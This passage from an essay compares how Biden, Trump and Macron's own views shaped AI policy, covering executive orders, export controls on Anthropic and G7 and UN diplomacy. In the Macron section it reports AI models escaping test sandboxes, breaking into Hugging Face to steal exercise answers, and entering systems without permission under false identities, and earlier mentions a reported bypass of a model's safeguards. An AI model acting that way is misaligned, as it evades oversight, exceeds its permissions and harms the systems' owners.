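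A demonstration in early April 2023 is a better parallel with Reagan. As Biden watched, an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden was "wowed", Diamond wrote, and by the end of the meeting he had reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority. According to NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*, a senior official later said that what Biden saw had "deepened his conviction" to move fast. But Biden's officials had arranged the demonstration and had been treating AI as a priority for weeks, whereas Reagan had taken his question to his officials himself.

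### How far to trust the aides

The aides saw Biden's reaction to AI firsthand, and their accounts broadly agree. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, told the Associated Press (2023) that he was "laser-focused" on understanding AI and moved quickly to its consequences. She said this well before he signed the executive order, so the picture of an engaged president predates the ceremony. Biden's behaviour at the signing also supports it. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden, 2023), he joked about hearing a clone of his own voice ("When the hell did I say that?") and insisted that such a fake could fool even the person it copied, in what reads like a favourite story.

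On the other hand, Biden was running for a second term, and many voters thought he was too old. In his memoir *Promise Me, America*, published in November 2026, he still complains about the story that had taken hold, "That I was too old. That I was declining mentally" (quoted in Barrow, 2026, *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years*). Accounts of a curious president who let meetings overrun were useful to his staff, whether or not they were true. The film anecdote is more credible in this respect, because it invited mockery and an aide concerned only with Biden's image would have left it out.

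A bigger difficulty is that the aides may have been describing their own worries. In the spring of 2023 Reed met three experts from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit he had helped to set up. They warned him that new tools would soon mimic a voice from three seconds of speech. That autumn Reed used the three-second figure to explain what had alarmed Biden, and Biden used it at the signing. Reed also told Politico that voice cloning "keeps me up at night". The figure circulated widely that year, so the match proves little, but the fear could easily have passed from the experts to Reed and then to Biden.

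Zients's account raises the same problem. In June he told CNN, as his own opinion, that on AI "you've got to measure time in weeks" and that slow rules would be "leapfrogged by the technology". In October he attributed much the same thought to Biden. Several people familiar with the White House's work credited Zients with the faster pace, and one senior official called him an "accelerator". If Biden got the belief from his staff, he could still have held it sincerely, but it is hard to argue that it prompted their work.

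Reed told a similar story about two years after the order, in Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*. He said deepfakes "scared the heck out of" Biden because governments and societies depend on trust. Reed no longer had a campaign to help, which makes his account a little more persuasive. But by then he was head of AI at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns about technology and children, and deepfakes were still among his own main concerns. He also admitted that most of the White House had not seen ChatGPT coming, and said that the few who had worried earlier did so mainly for reasons of national security.

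Biden's distrust of technology companies was on record well before ChatGPT existed. While campaigning for president in 2020, he called for an end to the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Boak and O'Brien reported his view that the government had acted too late on social media. This distrust probably accounts for some of what his aides later described as alarm about AI.

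### Whose worries are in the order

The order gave agencies a long list of tasks, with deadlines of 90 to 365 days. *On the Executive Order*, a close reading of the whole text, concluded that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government".

| Subject | What the order required | Whose reported worry it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes and fraud | The Commerce Department to develop standards for labelling AI-generated content | Biden and Reed |
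| Testing | Developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share safety-test results | National security staff and outside experts |
| Weapons and hacking | The Energy Department to guard against chemical, biological and nuclear risks; the Defense and Homeland Security departments to build cyber defences | National security staff |
| Discrimination | Guidance for landlords, federal contractors and federal programmes | Reed and civil rights groups |
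| Jobs | A report on AI's effects on the labour market | Labour groups and Biden |

The evidence of Biden's personal influence is strongest for labelling. Boak and O'Brien reported that he prioritised it because of the possibility of false images and sounds, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from scammers who call posing as relatives. However, the companies had already promised in July to work on labelling.

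The testing rules have a different history. Jason Matheny, a White House official in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic, to help with AI policy, according to *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Matheny then left to run RAND, a research organisation. In a hostile letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on testing and reporting. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had made only initial recommendations for some provisions.

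Buchanan became Biden's top adviser on AI. In 2026 he told the Washington Examiner that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". That may well be true, but it does not show who had the ideas. In March 2025 the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him for a podcast episode called *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein introduced him as someone who believed that AI able to beat humans at almost any cognitive task, or something like it, would arrive soon. The aides who described Biden's fears in 2023 did not attribute that belief to the president.

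Aides most often described Biden as worried about fakes, but the order's provisions on them were among its weaker ones, since Commerce was only to produce standards and guidance on labelling. The main binding demand on AI companies addressed the staff's worry about dangerous capabilities. For the testing rules, Biden could invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence. He had no similar power to make companies label a video, so the weaker provisions don't show that he cared less about fakes. Reed told Sidecar that an executive order cannot do what the president has no legal authority to do.

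The division between president and staff is not clean either. Reed told Politico that the White House worried about home-made bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". At the signing of the executive order, Biden said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used". The order required companies to report test results, but nobody had to approve a model before its release. Biden may have misunderstood the order or been describing the rule he would have liked.

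After a phone call in June 2023, Biden also asked Barack Obama to advise his team, and the two men's staffs were in touch about a dozen times before Biden signed the executive order, NBC News reported. In ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, one of Obama's aides confirmed his part. Obama pressed technology companies to accept outside testing and to think about bias and false information as well as national security. Biden's own decision to ask for his help is good evidence that he cared about the result. It also shows that another leading Democrat already held similar views.

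On the substitution test, the order probably did not depend on Biden's own alarm. The White House's science and technology office, with guidance from Reed, had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and Vice President Harris had led the May meeting with the companies. Another Democratic president with this staff would probably have signed something similar, although perhaps later and with less about fake voices. A Republican might well not have signed one, and Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Biden also gave up little by signing it, since by Reed's account the companies were "eager" to make the commitments at its core.

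### Biden and Xi

Biden also raised AI with Xi Jinping. When they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. A year later, in Lima, both men affirmed that people, not AI, must keep control over any "decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

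Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the statement to reporters that day, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The two countries had never said this together before, and had not managed to at Woodside. A reporter pointed out that China had declined to join a similar declaration in Seoul only weeks earlier. Sullivan described the danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he called the statement a place to start. He did not believe that anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI.

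The promise required almost no change in American policy. The Defense Department had committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, and *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that Biden repeated the position in a memorandum a few weeks before Lima. Any concession came from Beijing. Biden deserves credit for pursuing the subject with Xi, but it was not among the fears his aides had described in 2023. He had worked on arms control since his years in the Senate, and he might have wanted the statement because of his beliefs about nuclear weapons rather than about AI.

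His last big speeches covered both sets of worries. At the United Nations in September 2024 he listed deepfakes and disinformation among AI's risks, followed by new pathogens and bioweapons. In his farewell address in January 2025 he suggested that AI might be the most consequential technology of all time and insisted that America, not China, had to lead in it. By then he had no more elections to fight, so he had less reason to say what voters wanted to hear. But his speechwriters may have been reusing a line, since he had already called AI "the most consequential technology of our time" when he signed the order.

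## Donald Trump's dismissal of AI risk: decisions against officials' advice

Because Biden and his staff agreed about AI, it is hard to separate his worries from theirs. Donald Trump, the Republican who succeeded him in January 2025, has disagreed about AI with some of his most senior officials, which is strong evidence about the role of his own views. A president and his treasury secretary serve the same country, face the same rival in China and can read the same intelligence. If they still want different policies, neither the office nor the national interest can explain the difference, so it must come from the president's own views or the influence of the last person he spoke to.

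Comparing a president's decisions with his officials' advice is an imperfect way to identify his personal convictions. Officials defend their departments, and a treasury secretary will think first about banks, while a president also has to consider voters and donors. The comparison also requires officials to be fairly united, because a president who rejects one faction's advice may be taking another's.

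### The order Trump called off in May 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release for fear that hackers would use it to attack critical infrastructure. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried that such attacks could destabilise the banking system. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had seldom dealt with AI policy but took his concern seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Both met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), although the government and Anthropic were fighting in court. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

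By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a role in vetting new models. The administration had begun by removing Biden's controls, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributed the sharp turn to advances that no government could safely ignore. Officials also feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

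Trump's officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines in the US). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, quickly played this down. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed to run the tests. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the work was going.

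The resulting draft executive order was mild. Companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that several departments had spent weeks negotiating the wording, and that at least two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the draft. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May.

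Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his White House post in March but remained on the president's council of science advisers. Earlier that week he attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, but on Thursday he phoned Trump and argued against it. According to Politico, as cited by Kahn, Sacks feared that the voluntary review would in practice work as a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who were both developing advanced models, reportedly made similar calls.

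Trump called off the signing hours before it was due, while some of the executives were still travelling to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

Wiles and Bessent had no warning and were angry, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), as summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reported that two senior officials had told Politico the West Wing was split into three camps. Sacks's camp wanted light regulation to help American companies compete with China. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted higher barriers around models like Mythos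 to keep China from getting hold of them. Wiles and Bessent wanted the early look at new models that the order would have provided, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*.

Trump therefore sided with the camp whose best-known member had already left the staff. Most of the details come from unnamed officials, and the losing side had a motive to attribute its loss to an ambush. Trump himself confirmed only that he objected to something in the text and was thinking about China.

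### The order he signed in June

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order in private. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to design a scheme in which companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. One clause bars using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

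The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The later version cut the review from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle but "lost the war".

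The telephone calls had delayed the order by twelve days and shortened a review that was voluntary anyway. Sacks feared that a later government would make the review compulsory, but that could happen just as easily under the version Trump signed, so Trump cannot have found that objection decisive. The complaint about delay seems to have counted for more, since the change was to the review's length. Wiles and Bessent had pushed him to sign the shorter version. Trump's intervention explains the order's timing and part of its weakness, but the order exists because his officials persisted.

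The order had some effect. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had managed reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as part of a more cautious approach, along with a 6 June memorandum that required rigorous testing of AI used in national security. The memorandum also let the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicted with its policy. Klare connects this provision with the Anthropic dispute, so not all of the memorandum reflected caution about the technology.

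### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, his administration imposed it on one company, Anthropic. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreigner, anywhere, access to Mythos or Fable, a related, publicly released model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

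The trouble began when Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, reported a way round one of Fable's safeguards. Officials raised the report with Anthropic's leaders and felt that they had dismissed it, according to Axios (2026). Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might exploit the models. The Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) also included Anthropic's response that the method had exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could find too. A person close to Anthropic added that the government had tested Fable before its release on 9 June and had approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

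It is unclear how much of this was Trump's decision. Lutnick signed the letter, and the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Trump did stand behind it. When Axios asked him on 19 June whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had left the G7 summit at Évian thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart". The Miami Herald pointed out that nothing in the underlying dispute had changed.

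The controls lasted until 30 June. Anthropic then brought Fable back with filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and said it would give the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

This intervention was far harsher than the order Trump had called off in May, but it does not show that he had become worried about AI in general. The stated danger was that foreign spies would use an American product, which a president can fear while dismissing the risk of human extinction. The company was also already in conflict with his administration. But the episode counts against the idea that Trump objects to all control over AI companies. After resisting a review procedure that would have covered every leading developer in advance, he accepted an order against a single firm, which officials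 could lift once the firm satisfied them.

### From "dangerous" to "a sick conspiracy"

In interviews during the 2024 campaign, Trump called AI alarming and dangerous. He was partly worried about fakes, and complained to Fox Business that February about a fabricated clip of him promoting a product. His emphasis changed after he took office. As he signed his first order on AI in January 2025, he asked Sacks, "That should take us to the forefront, right?" Sacks replied, "Absolutely", The Information reported.

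By the summer of 2026, many of Trump's officials were more worried about AI than he was. After the June order, Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily to discuss risks and safeguards, according to the Wall Street Journal. Teams that included Vance studied attacks on power grids and water systems, sometimes with help from the National Security Agency and the CIA. They also discussed biological weapons. An incident in July involving OpenAI's systems increased fears of models acting outside human control. Trump remained committed to speeding up AI and dismissed a coordinated slowdown.

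On 10 September, as researchers at the leading AI companies publicly warned of extinction, reporters asked Trump whether he shared the concern. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about falling behind in the race, and put the American lead over China at about a year, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later he blamed "very negative forces" for the alarm, according to *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (CNA, 2026).

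On 14 September Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed credit for stopping Amodei from doing "potentially bad" things, apparently a reference to the June controls. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reproduced most of the post. During a live event that month, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

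Within a week, Trump went from saying he was not worried about AI to alleging a plot by those who were. Evidence could in principle change his judgement about AI, but someone who believes that the people giving the warnings are plotting will see further warnings as part of the plot.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump also rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman were about to ask the UN for oversight. Trump also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing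 parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). The comparison suggests that his view of AI safety comes partly from older disputes with scientists and international bodies, in which case his rejection of global rules is weaker evidence of what he thinks about the technology.

### After the speech

On 27 September Trump had a late private dinner with Amodei. A commentator quoted in *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday* (2026) noted that only a week earlier Trump had been "very dismissive" of such executives' concerns. The dinner did not lead to a slowdown or compulsory tests. Curi reported that in early October the administration was relying heavily on companies to police themselves through outside audits and reports to their boards.

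Trump also set up a "super intelligence" task force and made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI chief. The task force included people from both sides of the May dispute and had 120 days to make recommendations, so they were not due until early 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its chairmen, said Trump's instructions were to avoid bottlenecks to innovation and stay ahead while finding a safe way forward.

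In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the federal centre for testing AI were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. By then the centre's name included "Super Intelligence", according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Trump had urged the United Nations to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Though minor, the name is one of the clearest signs that his personal taste has influenced federal AI policy.

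### How good are his reasons?

Trump's main argument is that "whoever wins AI, wins". If the American lead is about a year, as he said, a 90-day review that held up American models for its full length while Chinese companies carried on would use up a quarter of that lead, and a 30-day review about a twelfth. By this reasoning, the change he obtained in the June order was worth having. The loss would probably be smaller in both cases, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials test the last one, and because no company had to take part.

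The argument also depends on the winner being able to control the AI it builds, which the worried researchers doubt. If they are right, a lead over China offers no protection. Trump has called their fears a hoax but has not explained why he thinks they are wrong. Someone who shared his confidence that the winner could control its AI could reasonably reach his conclusions about speed.

He also argues that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This is partly true. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws, and the letter to Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models offline within a day. But the Commerce Department had never used the power it invoked in that letter, and export control experts doubted that it covered models that customers use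 remotely. Prosecution comes only after the damage is done, and it requires a human culprit.

Kupor offers a more careful defence, telling Curi that it would be a mistake to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that then have unintended consequences. Sunak gave much the same reason for not legislating in 2023, when he was warning about extinction, so people who take the danger seriously can also find the argument persuasive. It is a stronger argument against detailed legislation than against a voluntary review, which officials could revise as they learned more.

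### Belief, the last caller or calculation

The events of 21 May make Trump look like a president who agrees with whoever spoke to him last. A few telephone calls outweighed weeks of work by several departments. He then signed nearly the same order after Wiles and Bessent lobbied him, and he softened towards Anthropic after meeting Amodei in France. The White House describes this as open-mindedness. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) quotes its spokesman Kush Desai as saying that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions".

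Trump does not seem to side always with the last person who called him. If he did, Wiles should have won most of the time, because few people have more access to a president than the chief of staff. But his public position hardened even though she and her colleagues met almost daily for months. He also evidently does not just repeat what technology billionaires tell him. Musk had lobbied against the voluntary review in May, but on 12 September he and Altman endorsed a plan by Amodei to pace the development of AI. Two days later Trump posted about the conspiracy.

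A settled belief explains this steadiness better. Trump has presented AI as a race since the start of his term, and he kept to that view when it was unpopular with his own supporters, which is some evidence that he means what he says. In May, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. Kahn reported that a poll that month found 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety first. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but other polls also found that most Republicans feared AI's effects.

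The belief may not have started with him. Basu credits Sacks with helping to build Trump's original agenda around removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. In January 2025, Trump knew he wanted to be at the forefront and asked Sacks, his adviser, whether the order would get him there. Most of what followed fits this pattern. Trump's aim of beating China stayed fixed, but his view of whether a particular measure would help depended on the people he trusted, who disagreed. This would explain how he could reject an order and sign a nearly identical one within two weeks without changing what he said about the race.

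Trump's calculations are harder to separate from his beliefs, because wanting to beat China is part of both. His electoral interests did not clearly favour either supporting or opposing testing. Opinion polls gave him a reason to support it, and a major cyberattack before the midterms would have hurt his party. Money gave him a reason to oppose it, because Sacks had endorsed an operation with more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. An adviser concerned only with votes would be unlikely to recommend calling the warnings a conspiracy seven weeks before an election.

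Trump had obvious reasons to protect a boom in AI investment, and the June order opens with a boast about one. But the May draft posed little threat to that boom, since two of the leading companies supported it. Fear of a market fall might explain the tone of his September remarks better than it explains the cancelled ceremony.

Wiles's departure as chief of staff will make it easier to tell how much the officials influenced Trump. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described her as the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. If the voluntary reviews lapse without her, that will suggest that Trump tolerated them only because she and Bessent kept pressing him. If they continue, he may have come to see them as compatible with winning the AI race.

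## Emmanuel Macron's changing position, 2023 to 2026

Emmanuel Macron has been president of France since May 2017. In December 2023 he complained that Europe was regulating AI too eagerly. In November 2026 he persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, to sign a text about outside testing, shutdown mechanisms and loss of control. His beliefs about AI, his circumstances, or both must have changed, because his temperament and the powers of the French presidency were the same on both dates.

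A weakness of following one leader over time is that almost everything else about AI changed too. Models became far more capable, some broke out of their test environments, and Washington briefly cut foreigners off from two of the best. If Macron grew more worried during the same months, the dates alone can't show which of these changes he was reacting to. The useful evidence comes from moments when fear of AI and fear of losing access to it would have led him to say or do different things.

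### Catching up with America and China, 2018 to 2024

Macron presented France's first national AI strategy in Paris in March 2018 and promised €1.5 billion in public money by 2022. He told the magazine Wired that week that AI would disrupt every kind of business and that he wanted France to take part in the disruption rather than just suffer it. He already had some worries about democracy, privacy and weapons that choose their own targets. He also proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, and France and Canada later launched an international partnership along those lines. His 2026 call for an international organisation for AI returned to an idea he had held for eight years, so it need not have come from a new fear.

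By late 2023 France had an AI company to protect, Mistral AI, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded in Paris that April. In November, during negotiations over the European Union's AI law, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister and was now an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, lobbied for the same outcome. The negotiators agreed on binding rules anyway. A few days later, in Toulouse, Macron warned that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". He pointed out that Britain would have no such rules, and that France and Britain were both far behind the Americans and the Chinese. France nevertheless approved the law in February 2024.

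Macron's complaint in Toulouse was mostly about who would have to obey the rules. In June 2023 he had told CNBC that he favoured global regulation of AI. A politician could consistently hold both views without a strong opinion about how dangerous AI is, because global rules would bind France's competitors, while European rules might bind only Mistral.

His advisers tended to agree with him. The committee that the government set up in September 2023 to recommend an AI policy included Cédric O, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, and Meta's Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of extinction fears. In its March 2024 report, the committee recommended about €5 billion a year in public investment for five years. Macron's enthusiasm for AI was already on record in 2018, so the committee can't have been its source. But in 2023 Sunak was listening to company chiefs who talked about extinction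 while Macron was listening to people who thought such talk was exaggerated, which may explain much of the difference between them.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

After Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, France named its own meeting the AI Action Summit. Macron put Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the 2023 committee, in charge of preparing it. Her team divided the work into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Testing dangerous models, the main business at Bletchley, became part of the trust theme.

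Macron personally promoted the summit. On its eve he posted a montage of deepfakes of himself, the kind of video that had alarmed Biden, and he urged French television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. He announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private and much of it from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. At the summit he advertised France's nuclear electricity to data centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and he promised simpler European rules.

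Researchers who feared catastrophe thought Macron had wasted the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, had led an international scientific report on the risks, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and received less than two weeks before the summit. He said afterwards that world leaders needed to take those risks much more seriously and had not done so in Paris. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency and more attention to security. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the summit's declaration.

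Macron's agenda was defensible. Many of the countries he invited have no AI industry, and their governments had more reason to fear missing out on AI than losing control of it. France also created a national institute for evaluating AI ten days before the summit, although it did so by linking existing public bodies.

Still, the summit agenda is good evidence of what Macron believed in February 2025. He had objected to the European law because it bound only Europe, but that objection did not apply to a summit attended by the United States and China. He had the scientists' report and was free to choose the subject. He chose investment, so he either doubted the warnings or thought that falling behind was the more urgent problem.

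### The lunch at Évian

Sixteen months later, on 17 June 2026, Macron brought AI executives to lunch with G7 leaders. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and the heads of smaller companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. The theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Macron urged the rich democracies to work together on regulating advanced models. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, summed up the mood as "we need something", and Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards.

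Five days into the American export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their response "strictly nationalist", objecting to the US acting alone. This is one of the few remarks in which he separates the danger of the models from the question of access to them.

But he put more effort into securing access to American AI. He told reporters that he had made a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He warned that American companies might lose value if their government could cut off foreign customers at will, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also wanted the countries' security agencies to start working together. These arguments mostly reflect a recent realization that the United States could cut off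 France's access.

Common safety standards could also serve that customer. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the lunch that the United States would lead any work on standards, and that standards could be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models. If so, a president who cared only about keeping French companies supplied would also have supported testing.

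Some outside experts saw Macron's position as bargaining. *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quoted Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought Macron was trying to "play China off of the U.S." to gain leverage. Macron had considered inviting Xi Jinping and had held a call with him before the summit. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset" about the controls, so Macron was not alone in his irritation.

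The controls cannot explain why the lunch took place, since nobody assembles more than a dozen chief executives and seven heads of government in five days. Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had frightened Scott Bessent in the spring, came early enough to have influenced the decision. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), written on the eve of the lunch, the political scientist John Kirton describes the model's release and the American ban as two shocks that forced every G7 leader to reconsider. Kirton inferred the leaders' reactions from their countries' interests and offers no testimony from inside their offices. If he is right, another leader chairing the G7 would probably also have put frontier AI on the agenda.

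Kirton counts only one earlier G7 summit with a formal session for private companies, a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, hosted by Nicolas Sarkozy. Two French presidents with different politics gave companies a formal session on a new technology, which suggests that the approach reflects the office as much as Macron himself.

### Hospitals, banks and vassals

The danger became less hypothetical over the summer, with two groups of incidents that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described in his article *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). In the first, between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, and stole the answers to the exercise they had been set. In the second, versions of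 Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

Barrot gives these incidents as the reason France called a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September, with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. He does not mention the American controls as a motive. This is the most direct explanation of French policy from anyone in the government. But Barrot was justifying a meeting of a body that deals with threats to peace, so he would have been unlikely to cite a wish for reliable access to Claude, even if that was also a motive.

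Barrot also writes "j'ai décidé" ("I decided") about summoning the executives. A foreign minister would not have done this against Macron's wishes, but Barrot's wording is a reason not to credit the president with everything France did that autumn. France also held the Council's rotating presidency in September, which made the meeting easier to arrange. Barrot had been digital minister in 2023, when France was fighting the European rules on general-purpose models. He moved in the same direction as Macron over the same three years, as one would expect if events had persuaded the French government generally.

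Macron gave his own account on 22 September, at the end of his last speech to the UN General Assembly as president. Global Issues' *Choose international order over ‘law of the jungle’, urges Macron* (2026) reports his warning that AI could threaten "the security of our States, of our hospitals, of our banks". He did not want the United States, China and a few companies to settle the rules among themselves. The threats he listed are those a government expects from hackers. They fit what Mythos and the July break-in had revealed, and are far less severe than the extinction Sunak had talked about.

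Macron asked countries that value their independence to pool computing power and investment and build a shared open-source frontier model, according to ДУМА's *Макрон призова за алтернативен изкуствен интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. "I don't want anyone to become the vassal of one of the great powers," he said, as translated in Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’ against ‘abuse of power by empires’* (2026).

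Macron's remedy of openness is hard to reconcile with his warning about AI-enabled hacking. If a model capable of endangering hospitals is published, anyone can copy it, remove its safeguards and use it to attack one, and nobody can recall the copies. A leader whose main fear was misuse would want fewer such models in circulation. Macron could reply that openness lets outsiders inspect a model, and that depending on two governments and a handful of companies is also dangerous. That is a serious argument, and he may well believe it, but it treats American and Chinese control of AI as a worse danger than misuse. A president who ranked the dangers that way would have behaved much as Macron did in 2018 and 2023.

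He kept returning to the subject in the following weeks. Speaking beside Pope Leo XIV in Paris on 25 September, he called for an international organisation for AI, as Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) reported. On 14 October he devoted a whole defence council to AI, according to Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. A defence council is a closed meeting of senior ministers and military chiefs, so devoting one to AI is slightly better evidence of real concern than a speech. Loupia contrasted this awkwardly with French companies' security obligations, which were waiting for a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had still not debated almost two years after the European deadline. Parliament shares the blame for that delay.

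### The Paris Call

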